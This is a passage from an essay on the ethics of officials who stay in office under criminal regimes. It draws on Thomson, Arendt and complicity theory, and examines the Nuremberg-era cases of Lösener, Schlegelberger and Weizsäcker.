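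This feeling has some basis, because as a regime becomes more dangerous there are more people to save, so N in the formula rises. But the regime is probably also listening to the official less and using his skills for worse things, so q falls and H rises. An official who thinks only about N will find more reason to stay every year. Hirschman thought that most officials who reasoned like this were justifying their own opportunism, though it could serve an important purpose if the official spoke out at the decisive moment.

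He was especially wary of the "official dissenter", the member of a government whose accepted role is to disagree. The dissenter agrees to keep discussions secret and follow the rules. As City Ethics explains, he then gives up his strongest leverage, the threat to resign in protest and tell the public what is happening.

James Thomson worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966, while the United States was getting deeper into the Vietnam War. *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (Thomson, 1968) describes an "effectiveness trap" he had seen there. An official's effectiveness is his standing with colleagues, which comes from his training, style and connections, and he can lose it by objecting too often. So he lets one decision pass to keep influence over a later one, and then does the same again. He also doesn't resign, because he would lose even a small chance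 of preventing something bad. Thomson found that senior men who were rich, famous and sure of their place in history kept quiet for the same reason.

Thomson's main example was George Ball, the under-secretary of state. When Ball began to express doubts about the Vietnam War, his colleagues made him the government's devil's advocate and occasionally asked him to argue against escalation. Thomson assumed that Ball felt he had fought for what was right, and that the others felt they had given him a fair hearing. The escalation continued. The case shows how a government can regularly listen to an objector without changing course, and how the objector can mistake being heard for having influence. It does not prove that Ball's staying was useless, since Thomson admitted that things might have got worse faster if Ball had kept silent or left earlier.

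Thomson was in the trap himself. His boss at the White House called him "my favorite dove", and he admitted that this gave him a considerable sense of dignity and acceptance. The administration also put doubters to work on public relations because it thought they were good at calming critics. One colleague, who had worked on Indochina since 1954 and had grave doubts about the war, spent three-quarters of his working days on this. Thomson himself had to prepare a White House pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and he fought unsuccessfully to add a question mark to the title.

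This is one insider's account of one government, so it cannot show how common the trap is. But Thomson and his colleagues found reasons to stay even though they could have resigned without risking prison. An official in a dictatorship has the same reasons to stay and more to fear from resigning.

MacAskill worries about something similar, that a person who takes a lucrative job to give money away will come to think like his colleagues and keep the money. He suggests announcing the plan publicly, so that abandoning it would be embarrassing. A secret opponent in a dictatorship cannot do this. His best option is probably to set a limit early and tell it to a friend who will hold him to it.

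### Arendt's objections

Arendt gave a simpler reason why such people do not leave. Those who choose the lesser evil, she wrote, "forget very quickly that they chose evil". An official who agrees to a bad measure to avoid a terrible one knows at first that it is bad. After he has defended it in meetings and built later work on it, he may come to see it as normal policy. The next measure will then seem like only a small step, because he will judge it against this one.

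She also thought totalitarian governments used the lesser evil deliberately, to get officials and the public used to accepting evil. The persecution of the Jews proceeded very gradually, and people accepted each new measure on the grounds that refusing to cooperate would make things worse, until, as she put it, nothing worse could possibly have happened. This is a serious problem for the balance premise. An official who compares each measure only with the next worse one can find that he did the right thing every time and still end up helping with mass murder. It would be better to compare his whole service with what would have happened if he had left at the start, but he cannot do that in advance because he does not know where the series will end.

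Arendt's third objection was that an adult who is said to obey a government, unlike a child who obeys, is really supporting it. No leader can accomplish anything without other people's help, she argued, so an official should be asked why he supported the regime, and "I was only obeying" does not answer that question. She allowed that staying inside might have made political sense if people had overthrown Hitler, or even tried to, in the very early stages.

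Arendt's critics called this "germ-proof moralism", meaning that she cared more about keeping her hands clean than about the people who would suffer. The charge has some force. If an official really can save 1,000 people, it is hard to see why they should die so that he can avoid working for a criminal. Arendt knew how severe it could be to refuse such trade-offs, and cited a Talmudic teaching that a community should not surrender one man even to secure its own safety.

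Williams thought the similar charge of squeamishness against Jim was powerful but did not settle anything. To call Jim squeamish is to treat his reluctance as just an unpleasant feeling, when it may be his sense that killing the man is wrong. But Williams did not think this meant Jim should refuse. An official who appeals to his own reluctance still has to explain why it should outweigh the lives of the people he could save.

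Luban began his study inclined to agree with Arendt and ended by calling her answer "too easy". If everyone had gone home in 1933, the regime would have collapsed, but very few people were going to do so, and each official has to decide knowing that. He also concluded that neither of the two lawyers he studied had lost his moral judgment in office, so the forgetting she described is a danger, not a certainty. He thought that if someone could do real good from inside Hitler's government, people could certainly do it in milder regimes. Two unusual cases cannot show how often this happens, but they refute the claim that it never does. Luban still thought only those who actually resisted could justify staying.

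Arendt's point about support is stronger for a whole civil service than for one member of it. Hitler could not have governed without his officials, but he could easily have replaced almost any one of them. Each official's responsibility for his own small part is a separate question from whether his leaving would have changed anything.

### Sharing the blame

In *On complicity and compromise* (2017), Chiara Lepora, who works for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin define complicity as a secondary contribution to a wrong that somebody else commits. They distinguish it from committing a wrong jointly, where everyone involved bears full responsibility, and from looking on without affecting what happens. The size of the contribution depends on how close it is to the harm, how often the person makes it, and whether anyone can reverse it.

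How much blame an accomplice deserves depends in their account on four factors: how bad the main wrong is, how responsible the accomplice is for his part in it, how much he contributes, and how far he shares the wrongdoer's purpose. Responsibility here means roughly how freely and knowingly he acted. *What is complicity?*, an online summary of their framework, gives the formula:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

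Nobody can measure these things precisely, but in the formula an official's secret opposition affects only the second part. If he hates the regime, the shared purpose is zero and that part disappears. An enthusiast and a secret opponent who do the same work equally freely, with the same effect, still have the same first part. To reduce it, the opponent has to contribute less to the crime. Someone who had no choice has little responsibility, which reduces both parts.

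On this account, a person can be right to stay and still deserve some blame, because the best available choice may involve taking part in something terrible. Luban applies the four factors to Bernhard Lösener, one of the two lawyers he discusses. Lösener helped draft the Nuremberg Laws against the Jews in 1935 and said he had fought to limit whom they covered. Luban thinks the drafting and the limiting were both real contributions, and that neither cancels out the other.

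## Softening a persecution while drafting its laws: Lösener and Schlegelberger

Bernhard Lösener had been the interior ministry's specialist on Jewish matters since 1933. By his own account, he was celebrating a promotion on the night of 13 September 1935 when his superior telephoned and told him to fly to Nuremberg in the morning. Hitler wanted to announce major laws at the Nazi Party rally there, but nobody had written them. Over the next two days, Lösener and a few colleagues drafted four versions of varying severity while party radicals in the room pressed for harsher terms, and Hitler chose the mildest version.

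One of the two laws banned marriage and sexual relations between Jews and other Germans. The other reduced Jews from citizens to nationals, a lower status. Lösener later wrote that he had regarded the laws as an outrage every minute he spent drafting them. He also called the outcome a great success and claimed some of the credit.

Luban tells this story mainly from a memoir Lösener wrote in 1950 and from his testimony at Nuremberg, and historians doubt parts of it. Officials had been planning such laws for longer than Lösener admitted. In June 1934 he attended a commission that debated whether to criminalize sex between Jews and other Germans, and he opposed doing so. Nobody has found the four drafts. Lösener also said that he had come to his post by pure chance, but the historian Cornelia Essner thinks he got it because of a public speech on "Races and the Jewish Question" in 1931. He had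 boasted that most of his audience of 450 joined the party afterwards. He had joined the party himself in 1930 and said he did so despite its antisemitism.

Lösener's main claim has held up better. In his introduction to *Legislating the Holocaust* (2001), an English edition of Lösener's memoir, Karl Schleunes concludes that Lösener belonged to a more moderate group of Nazi racists and did improve the legal position of people of part-Jewish descent.

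### Who counted as a Jew

Most of Lösener's disputes were over how much Jewish ancestry made someone legally a Jew. Under the civil service law of April 1933, an official could be dismissed for having one Jewish grandparent. Goebbels and Gerhard Wagner, the party's leading doctor, wanted to count anyone with one Jewish great-grandparent as a Jew, and the propagandist Julius Streicher wanted to include anyone with any Jewish ancestry. Lösener tried to confine the new laws to "full Jews". A decree of 14 November 1935 defined people with at least three Jewish grandparents as Jews. People with two counted as Jews only in certain cases, for example if they practised Judaism.

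The regime called the remaining people with one or two Jewish grandparents *Mischlinge*, or people of mixed race. The laws restricted them less than "full Jews", but they still had fewer rights than other Germans. A "half-Jew" needed permission from the interior minister and Hitler's deputy to marry a German with no Jewish grandparents, and a "quarter-Jew" could not marry a Jew. The classification became far more important in 1941, when the government began deporting "full Jews" to the East and had not yet decided what to do with "half-Jews".

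Lösener also worked on mixed marriages. In 1939 he kept some of these families out of the ghettos by arguing that it would be wrong to confine the non-Jewish spouse and the children. He later helped get some Jewish spouses exempted from wearing the yellow star. He thought his most important success was persuading Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS and the police, not to deport Jews who were married to non-Jews.

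He lost other fights. One paragraph of the November decree annulled the rules that almost every private club in Germany had used to exclude "non-Aryans". Within weeks Hitler verbally ordered that nobody enforce it. The paragraph stayed in print, and when other ministries asked what it meant, Lösener had to write them evasive answers.

His arguments were always practical. He warned, for example, that a wide definition might turn every German family with a Jewish relative against the regime. He said that anyone who talked to Hitler about pity had lost from the start, and he was probably right. But such arguments could help only people who had non-Jewish relatives, and not, for example, a woman with four Jewish grandparents and a Jewish husband.

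### The numbers he claimed

Lösener estimated that he had protected 100,000 half-Jews from the Nuremberg Laws and saved the lives of 20,000 Jews in mixed marriages. Luban accepts that he saved a great many people, perhaps thousands, but thinks these figures are too high. Lösener took them from race registers and census returns, not from counts of survivors. Only about 20,000 Jews survived in Germany, many of them by hiding, so he cannot have saved that many in mixed marriages alone. He also assumed that he had changed Himmler's mind, without knowing what else had influenced Himmler. The figure of 100,000 is harder to check, because people whom the law did not class as Jews may be missing from the count of survivors. It also refers to people he kept outside the Nuremberg Laws, so it is weak evidence of how many would otherwise have died.

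Luban has little doubt that the regime would have turned on the *Mischlinge* if Germany had won the war. Lösener wrote that the SS ignored the ministry's legal recommendations and was certain to succeed from the beginning. He therefore mostly gained these people time, which saved them because the Allies won. Delay can be valuable when one's own side may lose a war. But Lösener said that the laws had given Jews "a solid foundation for the future", and did not present his exemptions as a way of holding out until a German defeat.

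Lösener was sure that a zealous party member in his place would have caused untold misery. But the state secretary Wilhelm Stuckart, who would have chosen his successor, was largely on his side, though he complained that Lösener's obsession with the Nuremberg Laws annoyed people and kept the two of them from achieving more. The historian Deborah Hertz finds that state officials were generally less extreme than the party's race experts, partly because they wanted good relations with other countries. Lösener also said that many of his colleagues were fighting the party. If so, having allies supports his claim to have had influence, but it also makes him easier to replace, because a successor from the same ministry would probably have used much the same arguments.

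The largest gap in Lösener's account is his ordinary work. He held the post for about ten years, and the battles he described took up only part of that time. He says little about the rest, but he helped draft the decrees that put the laws into effect and co-wrote an official commentary on them. Because he was a specialist in the persecution of the Jews, his routine work probably added to the harm. Nobody can show that the balance premise holds for him without knowing how much it added. Luban does not have the same worry about the daily work of the other lawyer he studied, Helmuth James von Moltke, who tried to make the army obey international law.

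Luban thinks the concrete good Lösener did far outweighed any normalisation. He may be right, but he is weighing the help Lösener described against a harm that would not have appeared in the files.

### Why the two contributions do not cancel

If Lösener had stayed in Berlin that September, the Nuremberg Laws would still have passed and would probably have covered more people. His distinctive contribution was to narrow them, so on this view he did not cause the persecution at all.

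Luban thinks this is incomplete, because Lösener probably also worked on the clauses that imposed the persecution. Someone who writes a clause has caused it to exist, even if a colleague would otherwise have written the same words an hour later. The colleague's readiness may, however, make the writer less guilty.

The drafters' work also helped and harmed different people. A half-Jewish clerk may have owed his safety to Lösener. A Jewish woman whom the law forbade to marry her fiancé gained nothing from the clerk's exemption, and her complaint against the drafters was the same whether they had exempted one person or 100,000. Weighing the gains against the losses can help to decide whether Lösener should have stayed, but he remains responsible to her whatever the result.

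Sometimes the same clause softened the persecution and made it easier to carry out. To exempt half-Jews, the November decree had to define exactly who counted as a full Jew, which gave every office in Germany the same rule for identifying the people it was to persecute. Lösener saw this precision as a protection, arguing that local officials had been acting without restraint and that Jews now knew their legal position. A national organisation of German Jews also hoped at the time that the laws would make a bearable relationship with other Germans possible.

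After the war, Lösener still maintained that the worst persecution happened "despite" the Nuremberg Laws. Luban calls this self-deception, because laws that made racism official prepared the public for something more extreme. *The Nuremberg Laws*, a collection of research for their eightieth anniversary, also treats them as a crucial step towards extermination. Although a lawyer in 1935 could not have foreseen the death camps, he could see that Hitler had set aside part of the November decree within weeks.

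Lösener's blame also depends on how far he shared the regime's purpose. In a 1936 pamphlet he called it "the only healthy view" that race should come before citizenship, and he complained that the Weimar Republic had naturalised Jews from eastern Europe. But he also wrote that Nazi doctrine did not rank the German and Jewish races by worth, and that the laws were meant to begin peaceful relations between the two peoples. Stuckart and his colleague Hans Globke, by contrast, wrote in their commentary of the natural inequality of human beings.

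The legal historian James Whitman calls Lösener a reprehensible antisemite who later tried to whitewash his record. Luban thinks this verdict is too quick. Lösener published his gentler reading of the laws when he had no Allied court to impress, and he may have hoped that officials would follow it. He seems to have wanted Jews to live in Germany safely, as second-class subjects. This aim was much less harsh than the party's, but it was still racist, and the laws he drafted served it.

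### The sterilisation proposal

Shortly before Christmas 1941, Lösener learned that Jews deported from Germany had been massacred near Riga, and he asked Stuckart for a transfer. When Stuckart pointed out that the killings were happening on the highest orders, Lösener gestured to his own chest and said that a judge in there told him what to do. Unlike many officials, he had a limit, and this is the best evidence for the exit premise in his case. But he did not start his new job for another fifteen months, and in the meantime he kept handling the most urgent business of the old one. He was afraid that people would connect the killings with his name and asked for his transfer to be made as public as possible, but he did not say that he felt complicit.

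After the mass murders had begun, Lösener drafted a letter for Stuckart recommending the sterilisation of all half-Jews. He later said that the SS wanted to kill them and that he had to offer its leaders an alternative they might accept. He also said that he and Stuckart had first satisfied themselves that sterilising so many people was technically impossible. If this is true, the letter was a bluff, and it may have helped to keep people alive. But officials elsewhere could not have known that, and at least one took up the idea.

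Lösener was a prosecution witness at Stuckart's trial, although Luban thinks his testimony did more to excuse Stuckart than to incriminate him. Lösener had resisted the regime in 1944 by sheltering a couple wanted over the plot to kill Hitler, and the Gestapo had imprisoned him for treason. According to a catalogue entry of the European Holocaust Research Infrastructure, he came through denazification unscathed, worked briefly for an American Jewish relief organisation and then returned to government service.

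### Schlegelberger at the justice ministry

Franz Schlegelberger took up the idea. On 5 April 1942 he wrote to Hans Lammers, the head of Hitler's chancellery, that he agreed with a letter the interior minister had sent in February, which probably made the same proposal as Lösener's draft. He wanted to leave quarter-Jews alone, along with half-Jews who could not have children. All other half-Jews were to choose between sterilisation and "evacuation" with the Jews.

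Schlegelberger was a legal scholar who had written several books. He became state secretary in the justice ministry in 1931 and ran the ministry from January 1941, when the minister, Franz Gürtner, died, until August 1942. He joined the Nazi Party only in 1938, on Hitler's orders. In 1947 he was a defendant in the Justice Case, in which an American court, Military Tribunal III, tried judges, prosecutors and ministry officials. He cited the letter about half-Jews as evidence that he had resisted. The tribunal's *Opinion and Judgment* calls his ideas about Jews less brutal than those of his associates but hardly humane. The judges wrote that he had offered the half-Jews only a free choice between the two horns of a dilemma.

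Schlegelberger's broader defence was that Himmler's police were constantly trying to take over criminal justice. If he had resigned, he said, a worse man would have replaced him and the police would have succeeded. The tribunal agreed that the police threat was real. But several cases in Famous Trials' *United States of America v. Alstötter et al* show that he had held it off largely by doing what Hitler and the police wanted.

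In October 1941 Lammers told Schlegelberger that Hitler wanted the death penalty for Markus Luftgas, a Jew sentenced to two and a half years in prison for hoarding eggs. Four days later Schlegelberger replied that he had handed Luftgas to the Gestapo for execution. The next spring Hitler telephoned to complain that Ewald Schlitt had received only a prison sentence. Schlegelberger had the case reopened, and Schlitt was soon executed. Schlegelberger had invited such complaints in March 1941, when he wrote to Hitler that it would be invaluable to know which verdicts displeased him.

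Schlegelberger also helped the police directly. A farmhand facing the death penalty told the court that a policeman named Klinzmann had beaten a confession out of him. A judge whom the tribunal called courageous then convicted Klinzmann of brutality. After Himmler protested, Schlegelberger cancelled the sentence and had the conviction struck from Klinzmann's record. Himmler thanked him and promoted Klinzmann.

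Schlegelberger's legislation affected many more people. In April 1941 he sent Lammers a draft of a special criminal law for Poles and Jews in the territories Germany had annexed. The tribunal found that this draft was the basis for the law the government issued that December. The law let courts impose the death penalty where the ordinary penalty was lower, and in January 1942 Schlegelberger allowed prosecutors to apply it to earlier offences. Courts convicted 61,836 people under it in 1942. He also signed the decree that made his ministry responsible for trying "Night and Fog" prisoners, people whom the Germans had secretly taken from occupied countries.

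### The worse man arrives

Schlegelberger resigned in August 1942. Hitler sent him a letter of thanks and 100,000 Reichsmarks, and later gave him special permission to spend the money on a farm. His successor was Otto Thierack, whom Hitler authorised to depart from any existing law.

Thierack was as bad as Schlegelberger had feared. On 18 September, within a month of his taking office, the ministry agreed to give the SS "antisocial" prisoners who had finished their sentences, so that it could work them to death, according to Military Tribunal III. In October Thierack told the party leadership that he intended to leave criminal proceedings against Poles, Russians, Jews and Gypsies to Himmler, because the courts could contribute little to exterminating them. A ministry official later said that about 12,000 inmates had been assigned for transfer to the Gestapo.

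Thierack also began sending judges secret letters about how to decide cases. One concerned a town that had refused Jews a special coffee ration and fined those who applied for it. About 500 of them appealed, and in November 1941, while Schlegelberger was in charge, a judge ruled in their favour. Thierack rebuked the judge for embarrassing a German authority to the advantage of Jews. A judge could still occasionally protect people under Schlegelberger, though Schlegelberger deserves no particular credit for this ruling.

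The tribunal conceded that there was "much truth" in Schlegelberger's prediction but still rejected his defence. It found that he and his colleagues had taken over the "dirty work" themselves, using the courts against Poles, Jews and political opponents, to keep Hitler's favour and hold off the police. The police later killed far more people, but the tribunal called that "cold comfort" to the survivors of those courts. The judges also noticed that many defendants contradicted themselves by claiming not to have known what Himmler's organisation was doing, since they could hardly have stayed to keep him out of the justice system, as they said they had, without knowing roughly what they were trying to prevent.

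Schlegelberger's case is therefore unusual, because events bore out his premise that someone worse would replace him, yet his defence still failed. The charges concerned his own acts. Thierack's crimes could not make handing over Luftgas any less of a crime, or show that Schlegelberger had prevented more harm than he added.

The best case for Schlegelberger is that he kept a man like Thierack from running the Justice Ministry for about a year and a half. Without him, the mass transfers to the SS might have begun in 1941, and some prisoners might have died sooner. The tribunal did not try to weigh this against the law on Poles and Jews or the Night and Fog trials, and the evidence may not allow it. The 61,836 convictions include some from Thierack's first months, and neither that figure nor the 12,000 transfers is a count of deaths.

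But Schlegelberger had also made his successor's work easier. He had accepted that Hitler could overrule the courts, and he had personally handed a prisoner over to the Gestapo to be killed. Thierack then did the same with whole categories of prisoners. The tribunal asked why the police should not kill tens of thousands if judges could kill thousands. To the extent that Schlegelberger's concessions prepared the way for Thierack, he cannot use Thierack's conduct to justify them.

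If fear of a worse successor was a good enough reason for Schlegelberger to stay while he drafted the law on Poles and Jews, it was still a good reason in August 1942, when he resigned and Thierack was about to take over. The tribunal thought that the cruelties had become too much for him, but also that he had left "under fire", so he may not have had much choice. The judges also thought he had left too late to undo the damage.

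The Nuremberg judges called Schlegelberger a tragic character and believed that he loathed the evil he did. They had also promised to consider each defendant's character and motives when sentencing. Even so, on 4 December 1947 they sentenced him to life imprisonment for war crimes and crimes against humanity. Oswald Rothaug, a judge whom they described as sadistic and evil, received the same sentence. Schlegelberger left prison in 1951 and drew a generous pension until he died.

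## Saying yes while claiming to mean no: the Weizsäcker judgment

Lösener and Schlegelberger said they had softened what the regime did, but Ernst von Weizsäcker claimed he had worked against it all along, using his official service as cover. He was state secretary of the Foreign Office under Foreign Minister Joachim von Ribbentrop from April 1938 until the spring of 1943. The Americans listed him first among the defendants in the Ministries Case, the longest of the Nuremberg trials after the main one, according to USHMM.

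Weizsäcker was a former naval officer who had joined the Foreign Office in 1920 and represented Germany in Norway and Switzerland. At his trial he admitted that he had looked like a willing collaborator to Ribbentrop and the outside world. The judges wrote in their *Judgment* that they would have to convict him on the papers he had signed or initialled unless he could explain them. His explanation was that he had never approved of Hitler's programme and had tried to sabotage the policy he seemed to be carrying out. He said that when he saw Hitler meant to go to war, he joined a group of generals and intelligence officers who planned to overthrow Hitler.

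### What the judges wanted as proof

The judges called the claim that a man said "yes" but meant "no" a defence "readily available to the most guilty", and said they would accept it only if other evidence fully corroborated it. They also recognised that someone plotting against a dictator could not leave obvious evidence. They therefore compared Weizsäcker's account with his acts, examining each invasion and deportation separately.

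Weizsäcker was a poor witness for himself. He could not remember important events and wanted to see a document before he would discuss anything. He had not mentioned resistance when he testified at the earlier trial of the Nazi leaders because, he explained, nobody had asked. He had also left it out of the affidavits he gave for subordinates facing denazification because, he said, he did not like to put himself in the limelight. According to Military Tribunal IV's *Orders and Memoranda on the Motions of Individual Defendants* (1949), it emerged afterwards that his own lawyers had told him to wait for the documents, advice the judges called improper.

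On the attack on Poland, however, the judges found the corroboration they wanted. Weizsäcker produced four memoranda about his efforts to keep the peace in the summer of 1939, which the judges thought suspiciously "pat", as if he had written them for posterity. But a diary that nobody suspected of being forged, kept by Ulrich von Hassell, a diplomat whom the regime executed in 1944, described Weizsäcker trying to get a Polish negotiator to Ribbentrop in time on 31 August 1939, the day before the invasion. The Italian foreign minister's diary recorded repeated alarms from his ambassador in Berlin, whom Weizsäcker had been urging to bring in Mussolini. In mid-August, about a week before Hitler and Stalin signed their pact, the British ambassador had reported a warning from Weizsäcker that the Soviet Union would end up taking a share of Poland.

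The judges concluded that Weizsäcker had used every means in his power to prevent the war with Poland, and they acquitted him on that charge. They did not hold his failure against him, and they disregarded his belligerent official statements because they accepted that he had been doing the opposite in private.

The judges were generous to Weizsäcker about other invasions too. In January 1940 he told the Belgian ambassador that he saw no particular reason for Belgium to be alarmed, although he had known for three months that Germany planned to invade. But he had advised Ribbentrop in writing against the invasion, and the judges gave him the benefit of the doubt, saying that "even heroes have their bad days". The prosecution also argued that he should have warned the Soviet ambassador in 1941. The judges refused to make it a crime not to warn an enemy, reasoning that a warning would have led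 to the deaths of German soldiers who had no part in the planning. They added that an official who knew of a coming aggression could still be guilty if he did not use the powers of his own post to prevent it.

Czechoslovakia was the exception. Under the Munich Agreement of September 1938, Germany took the country's border regions, and the four signatories were supposed to guarantee the rest. When the French ambassador raised the guarantee that December, Weizsäcker asked with a smile whether the matter could be forgotten. German troops occupied Prague in March 1939. Weizsäcker said he had tried to prevent this by ordering a reassuring report from the German legation there, sending a message to Britain through a banker, and making a significant gesture to the Italian ambassador. The judges called these steps "anemic" compared with what he had done before Munich. He had handled the diplomacy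 himself, knowing its purpose, and the judges convicted him.

### The letters of March 1942

On 9 March 1942 Adolf Eichmann wrote to the Foreign Office that the SS intended to deport 1,000 French and stateless Jews, whom the police had arrested the year before, from France to Auschwitz. He asked whether the ministry objected. On 11 March the SS asked to add another 5,000. Martin Luther, whose department in the ministry handled Jewish matters, telegraphed the embassy in Paris that day, and the embassy replied that it had no objection.

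Ernst Woermann, head of the ministry's political division, approved a draft answer stating that the Foreign Office had "no misgivings". Weizsäcker changed this to "no objections" and added a few words about the police. Both men initialled it. Luther's subordinate Franz Rademacher sent it to the SS on 20 March, a week before the first train left France for Auschwitz.

The prosecution and defence disagreed over how to translate the words about the police. The prosecution read them as an instruction that the police should select the victims, and the defence as a description of people already in police records. The judges decided that the translation made no difference, because nobody had claimed that these people were criminals.

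Weizsäcker may have meant his other change to distance himself quietly, since an official can have misgivings without objecting. But the SS had asked only about objections, so he answered its question exactly. The judges thought the two phrases meant almost the same thing here.

Weizsäcker told the court that Hitler had been ordering frequent shootings of hostages in France, that these Jews were already interned there, and that they might have been in less danger in the East. The judges noticed that he called this only his probable reason. He also said that the name Auschwitz meant nothing to anybody at the time. In April 1949 the judges were willing to assume that he had not known Auschwitz was a death camp, but said that he knew what the SS had done to the Jews of Poland, the Baltic states and Russia.

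Weizsäcker also knew about a group of about 600 Dutch Jews whom the Germans had deported in 1941. In October of that year the Swedish minister, who represented Dutch interests in Berlin, told the Foreign Office that more than 400 of them had died in the Mauthausen concentration camp. Most had been young men, and the deaths seemed to fall on particular days. Woermann had reported their deportation to Weizsäcker and Ribbentrop in a note that put the word "work" in quotation marks. When the judges reviewed the case in December 1949, they said they had no reasonable doubt that Weizsäcker and Woermann understood deportation to the East to mean eventual death.

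Weizsäcker also argued that the Foreign Office had not started the deportation and could not have stopped it. This was hard to maintain because Eichmann had specifically asked for its view. Woermann said his signature meant only that he saw no valid political reason to oppose the plan. One of his own witnesses, a veteran of the ministry, reluctantly testified that an official who initialled a draft outwardly approved it, whatever his private reservations.

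Another such paper was a long report on the deportations that Luther wrote to Ribbentrop in August 1942 to justify his own part in them. According to the report, Weizsäcker and Woermann had told the German legation in Slovakia to ask for 20,000 young, strong Jews, and Weizsäcker had later signed the draft instructions for deporting the rest. Both men denied seeing the report and said its account of their cooperation was untrue. The prosecution then produced a copy with marks in brown pencil, the colour Ribbentrop had assigned to Weizsäcker. The judges traced many of the documents Luther had cited and concluded that Weizsäcker had seen the report. They doubted that even Luther, who had an obvious motive to spread the blame, would have risked inventing agreements with named superiors.

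### Why opposition was not a defence

Weizsäcker gave two reasons for staying in office while papers like these crossed his desk. He said he could help hold the opposition together by keeping its members in useful posts and passing information between them, and that he might be able to start peace negotiations or help them along. The judges wrote "We believe him", but treated his reasons only as grounds for a lighter sentence. They held that a man could not consent to imminent murder for the sake of one day getting rid of the chief murderer, which was only "a future hope".

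One of Weizsäcker's own witnesses gave the judges some support. Fabian von Schlabrendorff, who had taken part in the July 1944 plot to kill Hitler, testified that belonging to the resistance did not justify becoming a party to the murder of the Jews.

The judges ruled out any exchange of lives for the chance of a coup. Their ruling did not depend on how likely the coup was or on whether 6,000 people were too many to give up for it, so the balance premise played no part. Someone who judges acts by their consequences could reply that a successful coup in 1942 might have saved millions of people. Even a 1 per cent chance of saving a million would save 10,000 lives on average, which is more than the number on Eichmann's list.

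That reply works only if Weizsäcker had to consent in order to keep his place in the opposition, and he probably did not have to. He had disagreed with Ribbentrop for years without losing his post. In 1938 he told Ribbentrop that Germany would lose a war with the Western powers. By his own account, he offered to resign on 31 August 1939 and told Ribbentrop that he would be a swine not to say what he thought. That October, Ribbentrop treated him as a defeatist for opposing an offensive in the west. In April 1941 he put his case against invading the Soviet Union in writing. Objecting to a deportation in 1942 may have been riskier than objecting to a military campaign, but he already knew how to object in terms that Ribbentrop would accept.

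In the autumn of 1941, the German army in France arrested a number of foreign Jews, including Americans. Weizsäcker warned that holding the Americans could lead to reprisals against Germans abroad, and Ribbentrop approved his plan to ask for their release. In the summer of 1942, a German official in The Hague proposed stripping all Dutch Jews of their nationality so that Sweden could no longer intervene for them. Weizsäcker referred the idea to the ministry's lawyers, whose opinion prevented the decree. The judges gave him credit in both cases. In the American case, they said they cared about what he had advised, not the reasons he gave, because moral arguments would have been wasted on Ribbentrop.

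These efforts did little for most of the people in danger. Weizsäcker wrote that there was no objection to arresting Jews of European nationality. The trains from the Netherlands were already running when the lawyers gave their opinion, which also suggested that the police should stop releasing news of deaths in the camps. But the efforts show that he could object in writing, keep his job and sometimes get his way. In March 1942 he did not try to object, though the judges suggested he might have said that the deportation would turn the French against Germany and horrify the rest of the world.

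### "No" and "no objection"

The tribunal sentenced Weizsäcker and Woermann to seven years each in April 1949. Time reported that when guards led the grey-haired Weizsäcker into the dock, an American colonel's wife in the gallery whispered, "Why, look at that nice old man." Both men then asked the judges to correct what they said were errors in the verdict.

On 12 December 1949 the tribunal threw out Weizsäcker's conviction over Czechoslovakia and cut his sentence to five years. The judges still thought that he had known of Hitler's plans and that his attempts to warn the Western powers had been half-hearted. But the majority found that he had not planned or advised the invasion, and that he had made false statements to defend it only after it happened. Before the invasion, he had not misled the Czechs about their danger, and his answers to Britain and France had made clear that Germany was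 abandoning the guarantee. William Christianson, the presiding judge, dissented, writing that rereading the evidence had made him more certain of Weizsäcker's guilt.

The conviction for the deportation stood. Military Tribunal IV explained that the Foreign Office was the only German government body responsible for advising whether a proposed act broke international law. Its leaders could not force Hitler to listen, but they had an absolute duty to give truthful advice. If they had told the SS that the deportation was illegal, the court would have cleared them even if the SS had gone ahead anyway. Instead they said they had "no objection", which the judges called the "go ahead" signal and held to be a crime. The judges thought it idle to speculate about whether the SS would have heeded an objection.

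The two rulings are consistent, although only one freed Weizsäcker. His evasions about Czechoslovakia had not helped the invasion, because they had deceived nobody who mattered. A man who is secretly obstructing a policy can sometimes lie in its favour without advancing it. But Weizsäcker's answer to Eichmann, supposedly a disguise, helped the SS by giving Eichmann what he had asked for.

Weizsäcker did not serve his full five-year sentence, which the court counted from July 1947. John McCloy, the American High Commissioner for Germany, released him in October 1950, and Weizsäcker died the following summer.

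### Judge Powers's dissent

The third judge, Leon Powers, thought most of the convictions in the Ministries Case were wrong. *Judge Protests at Convictions of Most of Nazi Defendants*, an April 1949 newspaper report in Papers Past, describes his public protest. He accused his colleagues of holding that anyone who knew of a crime somewhere in the government and stayed in his post had approved it. He called this a "strange doctrine" for American lawyers to put forward, and suggested that the defendants were scapegoats for Nazi crimes in general.

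Such a rule would have made almost every senior official in Germany a criminal, but the majority did not apply it to Weizsäcker. He knew of proposals to shoot all the male Jews in Serbia, for instance, and remained state secretary. The judges acquitted him on that charge because he had kept the Foreign Office out of the matter, telling its representative there that the ministry had no say in what the army did to Jews inside Serbia.

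Powers also made a narrower argument about the March letters. He said the Foreign Office could object only on foreign policy grounds, and that none existed. On this view, Weizsäcker and Woermann had merely recorded that they had no right to object, and had not consented to anything.

The majority answered that the ministry was responsible for advising on law as well as on politics. Its leaders were wrong to consider only whether Germany would get away with a crime, and if anything, doing so made their conduct worse. Another government's consent to the deportation could not make murder legal, and the officials who gave it would be guilty too.

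Powers may well have been right about what the SS wanted to know. Eichmann was probably asking about trouble with other governments, and it is hard to imagine he wanted a legal opinion. But neither defendant claimed the deportation was lawful. The argument also fits poorly with Weizsäcker's own account. He said he had spent these years sabotaging the regime's policies from inside, while Powers defended him by saying he had answered a routine inquiry as any correct official would.

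### What the office entitled him to say

In effect, the court asked whether Weizsäcker had made the objection that his office entitled him to make. This test was fairly easy to pass, because it did not require him to resign, to succeed or to give a moral reason. He could have written that the deportation violated the Hague Convention on the laws of war, stayed in his post and gone on helping the plotters. A court could also apply the test without knowing what he had felt, because the ministry's files showed whether he had objected.

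The judges' test applied to Weizsäcker's advice, and passing it would not have cleared him of everything else he did. Under Law No. 10, an official who objected to a deportation and then helped to arrange it could still have been guilty of taking part. He might also object so often, and to so little effect, that his colleagues came to treat his objections as a formality, as happened to George Ball over Vietnam. The exoneration the judges described would have cleared such an official of a criminal charge, but it would not have shown that he had protected anyone by staying.

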